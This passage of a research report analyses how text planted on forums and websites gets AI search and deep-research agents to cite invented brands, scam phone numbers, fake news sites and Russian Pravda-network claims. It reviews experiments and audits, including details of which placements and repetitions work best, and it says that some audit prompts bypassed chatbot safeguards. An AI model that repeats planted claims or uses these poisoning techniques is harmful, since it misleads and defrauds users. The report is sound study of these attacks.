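| STORM | 76.2% | 55.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 34.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

Across all runs, 34–61% of reports cited the altered page and 22–37% mentioned the invented name. Among runs with exposure to the planted text, the mention rate was 38–51%, according to the study's results table. The abstract instead describes 38–51% as the share of reports that cite the planted text, and Luo and colleagues repeat this description.

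Zhang and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle to the attack is getting the planted text to the agent. This is true of Co-STORM's citations, because Co-STORM cited the altered page every time it received it. For mentions of the name, the main obstacle depends on the agent. Co-STORM and OmniThink more often failed to receive the text (39% and 43% of runs) than received it but left the name out of the report (30% and 36%). STORM failed to receive the text in 24% of runs and left the name out after receiving it in another 39%.

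The agents' designs explain some of the differences. Co-STORM puts every snippet it receives into its notes. STORM simulates several experts with different perspectives, and some of them leave the planted text out. OmniThink cuts its material into pieces and uses only the three that best match each section of the report, so it often leaves out the planted sentence.

Altering more pages usually made the attack more effective. When the researchers altered every page that came up from one forum, STORM's overall mention rate rose to 51.4%. OmniThink's exposure also rose, to 86.4%, but its mention rate fell slightly, to 20.0%.

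Results varied even more by topic than by agent. When agents were exposed to the planted comment, an invented roadside assistance company appeared in 45% of OmniThink's reports, 67% of Co-STORM's and all of STORM's. An invented cryptocurrency appeared in 22%, 30% and none, respectively. The researchers suggest that an unknown roadside assistance company fits naturally into a list of alternatives, while an unknown coin meets more "skepticism", but this explanation is a guess. Many of the topics also had only 11 questions, so one or two reports could change these percentages a lot.

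### Whole threads and supplements

Snippets favour the attacker because the planted sentence is about half as long as the genuine text beside it. The three agents normally see only snippets from Reddit because the site blocks their simple page requests. To test what happens when the agents can read more, the researchers took complete threads from a Reddit archive and added about 130 words to the end of each, altering three pages per topic.

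Burying the planted text in a thread weakened the attack but didn't stop it. The text was only 0.5 to 3.9% of what the agents retrieved, but when they were exposed to it, it still produced a mention in 52.5% of Co-STORM's reports, 40.6% of STORM's and 29.7% of OmniThink's. Across all reports, exposed or not, the rates were 18.8%, 30.7% and 18.3%. The rates with exposure were 9 to 12 points lower than in the snippet test that also altered three pages, even though the passage planted in the thread was ten times as long.

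The team later ran a separate test on supplements, after forums like r/Biohackers had reported covert promotion. They adapted 460 questions from Reddit posts, mostly about compounds with little reliable evidence, and gave them to Co-STORM. The planted snippets promoted a compound that did not exist. They reached Co-STORM for 99 questions (21.5%), and 46 reports (10%) mentioned the compound.

Given exposure, the mention rate was 46.5%, close to Co-STORM's rate in the main test. The overall rate was lower because the questions were more varied and the chosen pages came up less often. The researchers describe the 10% as recommendations, but they counted appearances of the name. Their published example contains only a statement that some users had switched to the invented compound and reported better results. That could still lead a reader to look for the compound, but it is weaker than advice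 to take it.

### What the simulation leaves open

The main snippet test assumes that the planted sentence appears in the snippet whenever the search engine returns the chosen page. But the search engine selects which text to show and may leave out a new comment in a long thread, so real exposure could be well below 57–76%. The researchers also chose pages from the agents' own search records, an advantage an outsider would lack.

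Zhang and colleagues also did not test how long planted comments last on a real forum before moderators remove them, how soon a search engine indexes them, or whether the same pages keep ranking well. On the other hand, they always put the text at the end, the least favourable position. In a real campaign, fake accounts could use votes to move a comment up the page.

All three agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The results are evidence about how these agents are built, but a stronger model might have treated the same snippet differently.

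For commercial products, the researchers could see only the citations in finished reports. User-generated pages made up 12.1% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research, and 102 of these pages recurred within a topic. Of the 748 citations from OpenAI's Deep Research, only three (0.4%) were to such pages. Gemini thus seems more open to this kind of attack, although OpenAI's agent may read forum pages that it does not cite.

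None of the 34 studies that Luo and colleagues reviewed had tested planted text from start to finish on a commercial deep-research product. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Chinese television investigation in March 2026 seeded the web with reviews of a fitness tracker that did not exist, and that several chatbots then recommended it. Planted material can therefore change what real assistants recommend, but the investigation used many pages rather than one comment.

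### Newer models

Three studies from 2026 tested what recent models do once planted material reaches them, so they provide evidence about the second factor in the formula but little about exposure.

Bi and colleagues gave ten models a simulated web of about 72,000 real pages, plus 770 planted pages promoting 154 invented brands, an average of five per brand. The models could search repeatedly and choose which pages to open. In the simplest version, the planted pages, typically personal or community posts, made claims without support. When exposed to these pages, Claude Opus 4.8 endorsed an invented brand in 29.7% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 33.3%. The other models ranged from 26.6% to 59.7%. When the planted pages included apparent certifications, ratings and reports, Claude's rate rose to 51.6%.

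So recent models are still vulnerable, although these rates are not directly comparable with the Cornell ones because Bi and colleagues counted only positive endorsements. As a rough guide, if Claude Opus 4.8 received planted text 21.5% of the time, as Co-STORM did in the supplement test, its 29.7% endorsement rate would mean an endorsement in about 6% of all answers (0.215 × 0.297).

In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) found a much wider spread between models. They asked 13 models for recommendations on health, finance, law and consumer technology, and put fabricated results in the first place or first three places in a list of ten. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the planted product. GPT-5.4 mini did in 0.8% of cases and Gemini 3 Flash in 31.4%.

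In *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, Luo and Chen (2026) got nearly the opposite ranking. They took real search results for 225 products, mostly in Chinese, and replaced the main brand name with an invented one in the top three pages. Gemini 3 Flash did best of the 12 models, recommending the invented brand in 13.3% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended it in about half.

The studies used different languages and products, but how they planted the material may matter more. Chen and colleagues added fabricated pages, which Claude Sonnet often flagged as possibly coordinated. Luo and Chen changed a name inside an otherwise genuine page, which left little to notice and removed the real competitor. A planted comment falls between these, because the page is genuine but the other brands remain. Luo and Chen also tried something similar, adding a promotional paragraph to an otherwise unchanged page.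 On average, this was the weakest of their three methods.

They also tested a single altered page on six models with freely available weights. In first place, the page fooled the two most vulnerable models in 27% of cases. In second to tenth place, it fooled the six models in only 1 to 4% of cases. Most planted comments would therefore be harmless if user-generated pages rarely ranked first, but they did so in 52% of the searches. Position may not always matter so much. Chen and colleagues moved groups of three planted results up and down Gemini 3 Flash's list and found no significant difference.

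It is also unclear whether reasoning before answering helps. Luo and Chen found that it made two small models easier to fool, one of them by 18 percentage points. Bi and colleagues found that it cut two other models' endorsements by 10 and 16 points under ordinary instructions. Their models could keep searching as they reasoned, while Luo and Chen's had only the pages they were given, which may explain the difference. Bi and colleagues also found that the two models they compared made fewer endorsements when they searched repeatedly than when they searched once.

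A model that does well on one task may not do well on another. GPT-5.4 mini, which almost never recommended a planted product, accepted 17 of 18 invented add-ons for AI agents when three fabricated sources agreed on them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted none, but in a related test without planted material, it rejected a genuine agent platform or its add-ons in 8 of 10 cases.

### When sources disagree

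Most of these experiments promote a name that nothing else on the web contradicts. A report on Mexican restaurants in Austin can include an invented restaurant without dropping any real ones. Influence operations often spread claims that other pages dispute, so their success also depends on how models choose between conflicting sources.

For *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), Wan, Wallace and Klein gave models pairs of real web passages that supported opposite answers to a disputed question, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and recorded how often the models' answers agreed with each passage. Models were much more likely to agree with passages that were more relevant to the question. Scientific references and a neutral tone, which people tend to value, had little effect or even made agreement less likely. In 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit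 to Manipulate AI Search*, Triedman gave a similar explanation for the Cornell results, saying that a short text can be especially convincing to a model when it closely resembles the query.

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models two tables with conflicting facts about an invented person, place or organisation, and attributed each table to a different kind of source. The models generally favoured government agencies, then newspapers, and placed named individuals and social media users last. This conflicts with Zhang's statement to 404 Media that models treat a random Reddit comment and a government article almost the same.

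Repetition reversed this. When the social media version appeared twice and the government version once, all 13 models switched to the social media version, even when both copies came from the same user. But when two users' names stood above a single copy, the models stayed with the government version. So the number of copies mattered far more than the number of people who vouched for the claim.

Chen and colleagues found the reverse for Gemini 3 Flash. Copies of one source made no difference, but the success rate rose from 39% with one source to 55% with two and 77% with three when the sources appeared independent. Schuster and colleagues used older models and forced a choice between two facts, while Chen and colleagues asked for open recommendations, so neither result refutes the other. Both suggest that a single comment is weaker than a claim that appears in several places.

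The order and mix of the documents can matter too. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) describes a primacy effect, in which early evidence anchors the answer and later reasoning fails to correct it. In *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026), GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 stated wrong answers more confidently as the share of misleading documents grew. The effect was noticeable even when about a third were misleading.

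What a model learned in training partly protects it. Luo and Chen asked models to name brands without any search results, and found that planted brands appeared least often in categories where the models agreed on the real brands. On average, the invented brand appeared in 23% of answers about phones and computers but 82% of answers about restaurants. So local businesses and obscure supplements are easier targets than subjects where models already have a settled answer.

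### Planted text that changes the search

Planted text can also redirect an agent's research, because the agent's later queries depend on what it has already read. *FORGE* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed that a few planted documents could steer an agent's follow-up questions and spread their content through the report. As the agent built on its own findings, the planted material moved from obvious framing into the argument's factual premises, where readers are less likely to question it.

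Luo and colleagues tested a version in which the planted text introduces a fictitious measure for comparing products. An agent that adopts the measure may then look for products that score well on it. Across 3,520 simulated research runs, the attacker's product became the top pick in 16 to 28% of reports. Ordinary promotional optimisation had almost no effect in the same test. These findings are compatible with the Cornell results and suggest that getting a name into a report is much easier than making it the top pick.

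## Who already plants text for AI assistants to find?

People already plant text for AI assistants to find. They do it to sell products, steal money, promote political candidates and make fun of AI. A BBC reporter did it to show how easy it was. Two of the five main cases used an online community, and the other three needed only websites.

A case counts as a successful attack on an assistant only if someone intended the text for AI systems and the text changed an answer. Few of the cases have good evidence of both.

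| What people planted | Where | Role of a community | Evidence that it was aimed at AI | What assistants did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion of peptides and hormones | r/Biohackers | Lent its credibility | The moderators' account | Unknown |
| A false hot dog eating champion | A reporter's own website | None | The reporter's own account | ChatGPT and Google repeated it |
| Scam phone numbers | Websites, including hacked ones | None | A security company's report | Perplexity and Google gave out the numbers |
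| Articles promoting candidates | 37 new websites | None | Files and formatting that suit AI crawlers | ChatGPT cited the sites in 19 responses |
| A story that Donald Trump had died of rabies | r/poisonai and a website | Circulated the story knowingly | The forum's stated aim | DuckDuckGo's assistant repeated it |

### Peptide sellers on r/Biohackers

The peptide and hormone sellers on r/Biohackers came closest to the social method, because they used a real community's reputation. Reddit is known for unfiltered opinions, which makes it one of the sources chatbots cite most, according to its executives and outside studies cited in Deccan Chronicle's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026). A recommendation from an apparent forum member benefits from that reputation in a way that one on a seller's own website does not.

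When the moderators announced their ban, they wrote that companies "are using us for AEO", meaning answer engine optimization, a marketing term for getting into AI answers. They also complained about a surge of interest in peptides and heavy AI use on the forum. Because they had several reasons for banning the two subjects, the breadth of the ban doesn't indicate how many covert posts there were.

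The moderators can see removed posts and patterns that ordinary readers miss, so they are reliable on whether the posting happened but less reliable on the motive. People who buy peptides read r/Biohackers, so a seller would have a reason to post there covertly even if no chatbot ever read the forum. The moderators' statement also doesn't establish that ChatGPT or Google recommended anything because of the posts. The Cornell supplement test makes that plausible, but it used altered search results rather than real posts.

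Koebler describes what the companies did as surreptitious spamming, which sounds more like Secondary Infektion's quick, disposable posting than the IRA's use of long-lived personas. If so, the companies put little work into building their own reputations and relied on the forum's.

### An open trade with a covert edge

The sellers were practising a covert form of generative engine optimization, which means writing or placing web content so that AI systems retrieve, cite or recommend it. Answer engine optimization (AEO) is another name for much the same practice. 404 Media describes a growing industry and a continuing contest between brands that try to manipulate AI tools and people who try to stop them.

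Much of this trade happens openly. For example, a company may publish a list of the best products in its field on its own blog and put itself first. Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, said in a Scientific American podcast interview, *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, that ChatGPT cites such a list about 44% of the time when people ask for the best of something. He was recalling another group's study, which he did not name, so the figure is only a rough indication.

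A company that ranks itself first under its own name does so openly, but users may not notice the bias when an assistant repeats the claim. Germain points out that anyone who reads on his own website that he is the best in the world will suspect him of bias. People who get the same claim from an assistant often see no link, or don't click on the one they see.

He also found worse examples, including information about a medical product that came from a fake study a company had put online, and financial advice that came from sponsored content. According to Newser, companies can also get their claims online by paying a service to distribute a press release.

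Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, sees little functional difference between this trade and deliberate sabotage. Depending on one's perspective, he told AdNews, "it might be poisoning, or it might be a brand campaign" (*Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems*, 2026). That describes the mechanism fairly, since an assistant receives a planted page the same way whoever wrote it, but it still matters to the user whether the claim is true and whether its author is hiding.

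It is less clear how well the trade works, given how little ordinary promotional optimisation achieved in the simulations by Luo and colleagues.

### The hot dog champion

Germain tested the method in 2026, after Lily Ray, a search optimisation expert, told him how widespread it was. He spent 20 minutes writing an article that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, based on a contest in South Dakota that never took place. He put himself first, followed by invented people and real reporters who had given permission. He published it on his personal website, which gets little traffic.

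Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews were repeating the ranking as fact. Claude did not, according to Newser's summary of Germain's BBC article.

Germain needed no community, false identity or help from readers, but he had chosen an extremely easy subject. Futurism explains that the trick works when an assistant's training data doesn't answer a question, so it has to search the web. Nobody else had written about hot dog eating among technology journalists, so his one page filled a data void that he had in effect invented.

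In a second test, Germain wrote about traffic police who were supposedly brilliant at hula-hooping. Kendra Pierre-Louis, the host of the Scientific American interview, searched for them on Google during the interview, and the AI Overview described invented officers in Portland and Miami. Her result is stronger evidence than Germain's word alone, but it comes from only one search.

Another reporter, Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider, then tried to take the hot dog title by publishing a rival article that ranked her first, but the chatbot she was testing still named Germain as champion. Germain's main explanation is that more pages repeated his claim by then, including a few blog posts and his own BBC article debunking it. This is a guess about a single failure. If he is right, people who debunk a planted claim can help it spread as organic spreaders do, because a search engine may count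 their pages as support for it.

The effect did not last. Gizmodo asked Google about the champion after the BBC story and got the answer that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot dog eating. After further prompting, Google's AI described a "misinformation case" involving an unnamed journalist. ChatGPT had also stopped repeating the claim. It isn't clear whether the companies intervened or whether articles about the hoax had displaced the original.

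### Fraud

Fraudsters have more to gain from a single wrong answer. A person who wants to phone an airline will usually dial whatever number the assistant gives, so fraudsters don't need to change anyone's opinions.

According to Gizmodo, the security company Aurascape reported that scammers had got their phone numbers into the answers of Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews. According to the press release *Aurascape Researchers Expose New AI Attack That Sends Travelers To Scam Airline*, carried by AM 920 The Answer, the researchers asked one assistant for the official Emirates reservations number. It gave them a scam call centre's number and described it as the official hotline. A question about booking a British Airways flight produced the same American number. Google's AI Overviews gave several more false numbers for Emirates, with step-by-step booking instructions.

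Frank on Fraud's *AI Search Poisoning*, a page by a fraud commentator, says the scammers put the numbers on hacked websites, among other places. It also describes a victim, a Las Vegas property developer who needed a shuttle and asked Google's AI for a cruise line's customer service number. The person who answered his call knew the pickup point and quoted accurate prices. The developer gave his credit card details and found fraudulent charges the next morning.

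This is good evidence that assistants have given out scam numbers and that at least one person lost control of his card as a result. It is weaker evidence that scammers meant to target assistants, because they have seeded fake support numbers for ordinary Google searches for years, and assistants can pick up those same pages. Aurascape's examples are individual queries, so they don't show how often assistants make the mistake. The company also has a commercial interest in the threat.

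Graphika, the firm that investigated Secondary Infektion, found scam numbers in searches for help with Apple Pay, Venmo and Cash App. Its report *Dial F for Fraud* describes how the scammers targeted people who were looking for somewhere to report a fraud and so were already in a hurry. The report warns that when an AI summary presents such a number as a "key contact", users may not notice that they have left the company's official pages. This warning is about how users may behave and doesn't count how many were fooled.

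Online shopping is the only area of fraud with measured rates. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a test in which the company Podqi asked three chatbots where to buy about 151 brands, whether the brands shipped abroad and what their regional websites were. Risky shops appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Some of these shops impersonated real retailers, some used the identities of defunct ones, and others sold imitations.

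Of the answers that showed a risky shop, 57% recommended it, 34% listed it without comment and 9% warned the shopper away. Smaller brands seemed to fare worst. This fits the earlier experiments, in which planted names did best where models had no settled answer.

But Podqi measured only what the chatbots showed, and the shops' owners may have built them to catch people using ordinary search engines. Podqi therefore gives rates but no evidence that anyone had AI in mind. Aurascape does attribute its phone-number cases to deliberate planting, but it gives no rate.

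### Imitation local news

The political case has better evidence of both. On 30 October 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections, the public broadcaster NPR reported that ChatGPT had cited a network of websites that looked like local news outlets and promoted Democratic House candidates. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026) summarizes NPR's findings in detail.

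The security firm VisionHeight had identified 37 websites in the network. All went up on 15 September, and all but one were registered within eight minutes. Ten posed as local news outlets, each promoting a single Democrat in a competitive House race. One of these, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published 16 stories, all about Sean McCann, a candidate in Michigan. Each of the ten candidates was also the only subject of a second website, which carried opinion articles urging people to vote for them.

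The operator seems to have had AI systems in mind. The sites explicitly allowed a long list of AI crawlers, and many articles were written as questions and answers. Every site also had an llms.txt file, a plain-text list of its articles for language models. Most websites don't have one. VisionHeight thought the operator might have used AI to write some of the articles, because so many appeared in batches.

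NPR put 37 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google search on 22 and 23 October. ChatGPT cited the network in 19 of its 37 responses (51%). Seventeen of these cited an imitation local outlet and two cited the network's state-level sites. So a site that was only five weeks old, with almost no readers and no standing in any community, could become a source for answers about an election. The IRA's personas took far longer to build a following.

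NPR presumably wrote its questions with the network in mind, and it asked each one only once, although a chatbot's answers can vary a great deal between attempts. The figure of half is therefore not an estimate of how often ChatGPT cites such sites when voters ask about politics in general.

The effect on the answers is less certain. When NPR asked which candidates in McCann's district cared about affordability, ChatGPT put McCann first, credited him with the most detailed published plan and linked to the Beacon. That looks like the result the operator wanted, but nobody knows what ChatGPT would have said without the Beacon, and McCann's plan may really have been the most detailed. After contacting OpenAI, NPR ran a query five more times. ChatGPT cited the Beacon every time but called McCann's plan the most detailed in only some of the answers.

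Gemini cited none of the network's sites, though it declined to answer seven of the questions. The sites did not appear on the first page of Google search or in its AI Overviews. An earlier clean-up of Google's search results may explain this more than any greater ability of its models to detect unreliable sites. In early October, VisionHeight had found at least one of the sites on Google's first page, above Ballotpedia, an established election reference site. Google said it had detected a policy violation there and acted quickly, and that its AI features depend on its search ranking.

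Nobody has established who runs the network. The Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee and JoAnna Mendoza, one of the candidates the network promoted, denied involvement. McCann and three Democratic political action committees did not respond to NPR. The concealment makes this an influence operation, although most of the sites were openly partisan and linked to sources such as voting records. Renée DiResta, who studies online influence campaigns at Georgetown University, told NPR that campaigns can reasonably adapt their message for chatbots, but that posing as news outlets is deceptive.

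*Phony 'news' portals surpass US newspaper sites, researchers say* (2024) reports that the research group NewsGuard had already identified at least 1,265 politically motivated sites posing as independent local news by June 2024. Those sites mostly had to attract human readers, but an operator who can reach voters through an assistant only needs the assistant to find the page.

### A forum that feeds AI nonsense

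Members of the subreddit r/poisonai post absurd falsehoods, hoping that AI companies will collect them. One post announced that a forthcoming video game had sold out until 2030. The Tom's Guide article *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* describes the forum as practically an inside joke. According to AdNews, the forum started in January 2026 and had about 46,000 followers by August, though followers don't necessarily post.

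The forum's members know where the material comes from, so they are not organic spreaders. Nobody has infiltrated or deceived them. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against the forum because its content is clearly satire.

Its best-known success came in June 2026. Members had been circulating a story that Vice President JD Vance had died of rabies. A later version claimed that he had infected President Trump, and that Trump had died on 7 June. By 25 June, DuckDuckGo's AI search feature, Search Assist, was showing users the claim that Trump had died of rabies. DuckDuckGo fixed the answer and said that someone had "deliberately tricked" the feature.

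Accounts differ on how the story reached the assistant. Tom's Guide reports that the assistant took it from Reddit. But according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026), the answer cited a false article on a website called WKNA49, together with an unrelated ABC News report. Tom's Guide calls WKNA49 an official news channel, which seems inconsistent with its article reporting the death as real. The story probably started on Reddit, WKNA49 presented it as news, and the assistant retrieved that version. It is unknown whether the website's operator knew the story was a joke.

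If this is right, the forum mattered because it supplied the story and kept it in circulation, while the assistant cited an ordinary website. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died of Rabies*, partly blames the AI for inventing connections between its sources.

This mistake is more surprising than the hot dog ranking because there is plenty of reliable material about whether the American president is alive. AdNews reports that the summary appeared when users asked whether he was dead. A planted claim can therefore sometimes displace accurate information even where there is no data void. But this was one search feature on one subject, and the error was so conspicuous that journalists soon found it and DuckDuckGo corrected it. A less noticeable falsehood, such as one about an obscure product, might have lasted longer.

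The forum aims to spoil what models learn, but this success must have come through live search, since the story was less than three weeks old. None of this shows whether the forum's posts have affected training.

Another protest targets training more directly, without using a forum. Poison Fountain, which began in January 2026, asks website owners to hide links to faulty computer code so that AI companies' crawlers will collect it. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, reports that a source told *The Register* the group's members work for major American AI companies. They want to damage the models, not make them repeat a particular claim. At launch, it was unclear how many website owners would take part or whether the companies could filter out the code.

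## Did the Pravda network change what chatbots say?

The Pravda network probably affected some chatbots' answers about obscure claims in early 2025. Nobody has shown that it changed what chatbots say about Russia or Ukraine more generally.

The Pravda network consists of websites that copy articles from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels, translate them by machine and present them as news. Some sites are aimed at a country or language group, such as Japan, Burkina Faso or Basque speakers, and others cover a subject, such as NATO or Emmanuel Macron. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed the operation in February 2024 under the name Portal Kombat and traced it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) put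 its size at about 150 sites aimed at 49 countries. Other counts range from 87 to 182, partly because many addresses redirect to one another.

*Russia's Pravda network in numbers*, a joint project of the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab and the Finnish company CheckFirst, shows where the network's articles come from. The news agencies TASS and RIA Novosti were the most cited outlets, with 136,000 and 99,000 articles, and a French-language Telegram channel accounted for another 53,600. The sites publish around the clock, which suggests that publishing is mostly automated.

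NewsGuard and Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) both reported that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. That figure is a projection from the American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), not a count for 2024. The group, a US nonprofit that studies disinformation, randomly picked ten of 97 sites, counted the articles each published over 48 hours in early 2025, and scaled the result up to the whole network and a full year. One Serbian-language site supplied more than half of the articles in the sample.

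The American Sunlight Project thought its estimate of 3.6 million articles for 2024 was too low, because its sample had missed some of the busiest sites. The site aimed at the United States published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, more than all ten sampled sites combined. But in April 2025, DFRLab and CheckFirst counted 3.7 million articles going back to 2023, leaving out some older Ukrainian sites. The network therefore presumably published well under 3.6 million in 2024 alone.

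Hardly anyone reads these articles on the network's own pages. The American site had 955 visits in December 2024, lasting 29 seconds on average. Half of the network's Telegram channels had eight subscribers or fewer. Its 12 working accounts on X had a median of 20 followers, and they all followed one another.

### The case for a machine audience

The American Sunlight Project concluded in February 2025 that the Pravda network's content was most likely meant for machines. It coined the term "LLM grooming" for publishing content in bulk so that language models pick it up and become more likely to reproduce a particular worldview.

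The group's evidence was mostly about how poorly the sites worked for human readers. They had no search function, photos and text overlapped, and scrolling often failed. Machine translation left obvious errors, such as "BRIKS" for BRICS in a Chinese article. The operators made no visible effort to gain followers, although other Russian propagandists have spent heavily on reaching human audiences. Yet they had optimised the sites for search engines, as Viginum had found, and they published identical articles at many web addresses. The group also noted that the Pravda sites appeared a few months after the release of ChatGPT.

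This inference is reasonable, but it is based on web design. The group also listed two other motives, which could operate at the same time. The operators might want to saturate the web so that people and other publications come across the material, or to make claims more believable by having people see them in several places. Search optimisation and duplication would serve those aims too. The timing is also weaker evidence than it looks, because DFRLab traces the oldest parts of the operation to 2014.

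Pravda's lack of human readers doesn't show that it was written for chatbots. Secondary Infektion published for six years to almost nobody, mostly before chatbots could search the web, and the most likely explanation is that it was bad at finding an audience. Pravda's operators may also just need large numbers to show whoever pays them. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) note in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

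The best-known statement of intent comes from John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who now produces propaganda in Moscow. He told a round table there in January 2025 that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". He has also boasted that his websites had "infected" about 35% of the world's artificial intelligence, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025). That figure has no known basis. Dougan was describing his own methods, and NewsGuard does not say that he runs Pravda.

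Better evidence of Russian intent emerged in June 2026, but it too concerns a different operation. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes leaked plans from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm under Western sanctions. Under the name Project 2026, the firm planned Wikipedia-style reference sites, media outlets and fake think tanks to shape how both people and chatbots understand politics. At least one Russian contractor has therefore written down the aim that the American Sunlight Project attributed to Pravda, but the evidence of intent for Pravda itself is still circumstantial.

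### How trusted pages came to link to it

The Pravda network relies on flooding rather than infiltration. Its operators don't study a forum or maintain a persona, and each site's only disguise is a news layout and a place name. But thousands of links to the network have appeared on pages that people trust, apparently without anyone having to join a community to put them there.

DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found 1,907 links to the network on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. This matters for chatbots because developers use Wikipedia heavily in training and assistants often retrieve it. But 79% of the links were in the Russian and Ukrainian editions, and only 133 were in English. Most led to crimea-news.com, a site that predates the Pravda brand. Many supported biographies or chronologies of the war, and the Ukrainian pages dealt largely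 with Russian military losses, which a Kremlin agent would be unlikely to document. Ordinary editors who needed a source for a local event probably added many of the links, though the link counts cannot rule out that operators added some.

The network also turned up in Community Notes, the corrections that users attach to posts on X. Of 153 notes that linked to it, most did so to debunk a claim.

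*Link by link* (2025), a report by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism and disinformation, found 919 websites outside the Pravda network that had linked to it within a year. ISD's researchers read one page from each of the 303 English-language sites. On 81% of these pages, the writer treated the Pravda article as credible. Another 11% identified it only as Russian, and 3% explained that it belonged to an influence operation. Most of the sites were blogs and other commentary, but pages in *The Atlantic*, *Politico* and *Forbes* also cited the network as an ordinary source.

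These writers were organic spreaders who presumably searched for something about Russia or Ukraine, found a Pravda copy and linked to it. A link can help the network even when the writer disputes the article, because search engines tend to treat links as a sign of relevance. ISD did not measure how much these links raised Pravda's rankings, so it is only a plausible guess that they affect what assistants retrieve.

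### Two audits

Two audits from spring 2025 tested whether chatbots repeated the network's claims, and they produced very different figures.

NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that Pravda sites had spread, including one that the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Donald Trump's social network, Truth Social. It presented each story in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the story was true, and as a request from someone trying to produce misinformation. These requests sometimes included instructions for getting round the chatbot's safeguards. The chatbots repeated the story in 33.55% of answers, refuted it in 48.22% and did neither in 18.22%.

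Alyukov and colleagues tested four chatbots with 13 prompts, running each prompt four times in Manchester and four times in Bern. Five prompts came from NewsGuard's report, three concerned well-known claims that the mainstream press had debunked, and five closely matched obscure Pravda stories, such as those about biological laboratories in Armenia. Only 5% of the answers supported the false claim.

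| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Published March 2025 | Run on 22 April 2025 |
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Different prompts | 45 | 13 |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| What counted as repeating a claim | Stating it as fact, or with only a caveat urging caution | Confirming it |
| Answers that repeated the claim | 33.55% | 5% |
| Answers that linked to Pravda | 12% | 8% |

The two audits agree much more closely on how often chatbots linked to Pravda sites than on how often they repeated false claims. In both, some of the links appeared in answers that rejected the story. Alyukov and colleagues found 34 answers with Pravda links, only four of which used them to support a false claim. About two-thirds of the others called the claim unverified or connected it to known disinformation, while the rest presented Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports". Only one answer identified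 the Pravda site itself as a source of disinformation.

Most of the answers that repeated false claims had no visible link to Pravda. NewsGuard's percentages work out to 151 answers that repeated a story, but only 56 of all the answers linked to the network, so at least 95 repeated a story without linking to it. Some of these came from the two chatbots, out of ten, that never cited sources. In the other audit, 17 of the 21 answers that supported false claims did not rely on a Pravda link. Gemini supported false claims most often, in 13.5% of its answers, while nearly all the Pravda links came from Microsoft's Copilot.

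NewsGuard's summary overstates its findings. It wrote that 3.6 million Pravda articles "are now incorporated in the outputs of Western AI systems", but the chatbots it tested cited 92 different articles. In 2024, NewsGuard had also found that chatbots repeated false stories from Dougan's separate network about 32% of the time, which is similar to its figure for Pravda. This suggests that the Pravda figure may reflect how chatbots respond to false stories in NewsGuard's type of test, whoever publishes them.

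### Why the figures differ

The wording of the prompts probably explains much of the gap. NewsGuard posed as a propagandist in a third of its prompts and assumed the false story was true in another third. If chatbots had repeated the false story in response to every propagandist prompt and no others, the overall rate would still have been 33.3%. NewsGuard did not publish separate rates for the three styles, so we can't work out from the overall rate how often chatbots repeat false stories to ordinary users. The rate for neutral prompts can't have been zero, though. One neutral prompt asked about a staged video in which fighters from Ukraine's Azov battalion appeared to burn an effigy of Trump. Four of the ten chatbots replied that the fighters had burned it.

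Alyukov and colleagues also criticise NewsGuard for using obscure prompts. Such prompts may represent real use poorly, but they don't explain the gap, since ten of the 13 prompts in Alyukov and colleagues' own study were obscure too.

Another part of the difference comes from how the two audits classified answers. An answer that repeats a story but warns the user to be careful counts as misinformation in NewsGuard's audit, but not necessarily in the one by Alyukov and colleagues. The effect may be modest. If the second audit had counted the ten or so answers that presented Pravda as one side of a dispute as repetition, its rate would have risen from 5% to about 7%. Including answers that hedged without linking to Pravda could raise it further, by an unknown amount.

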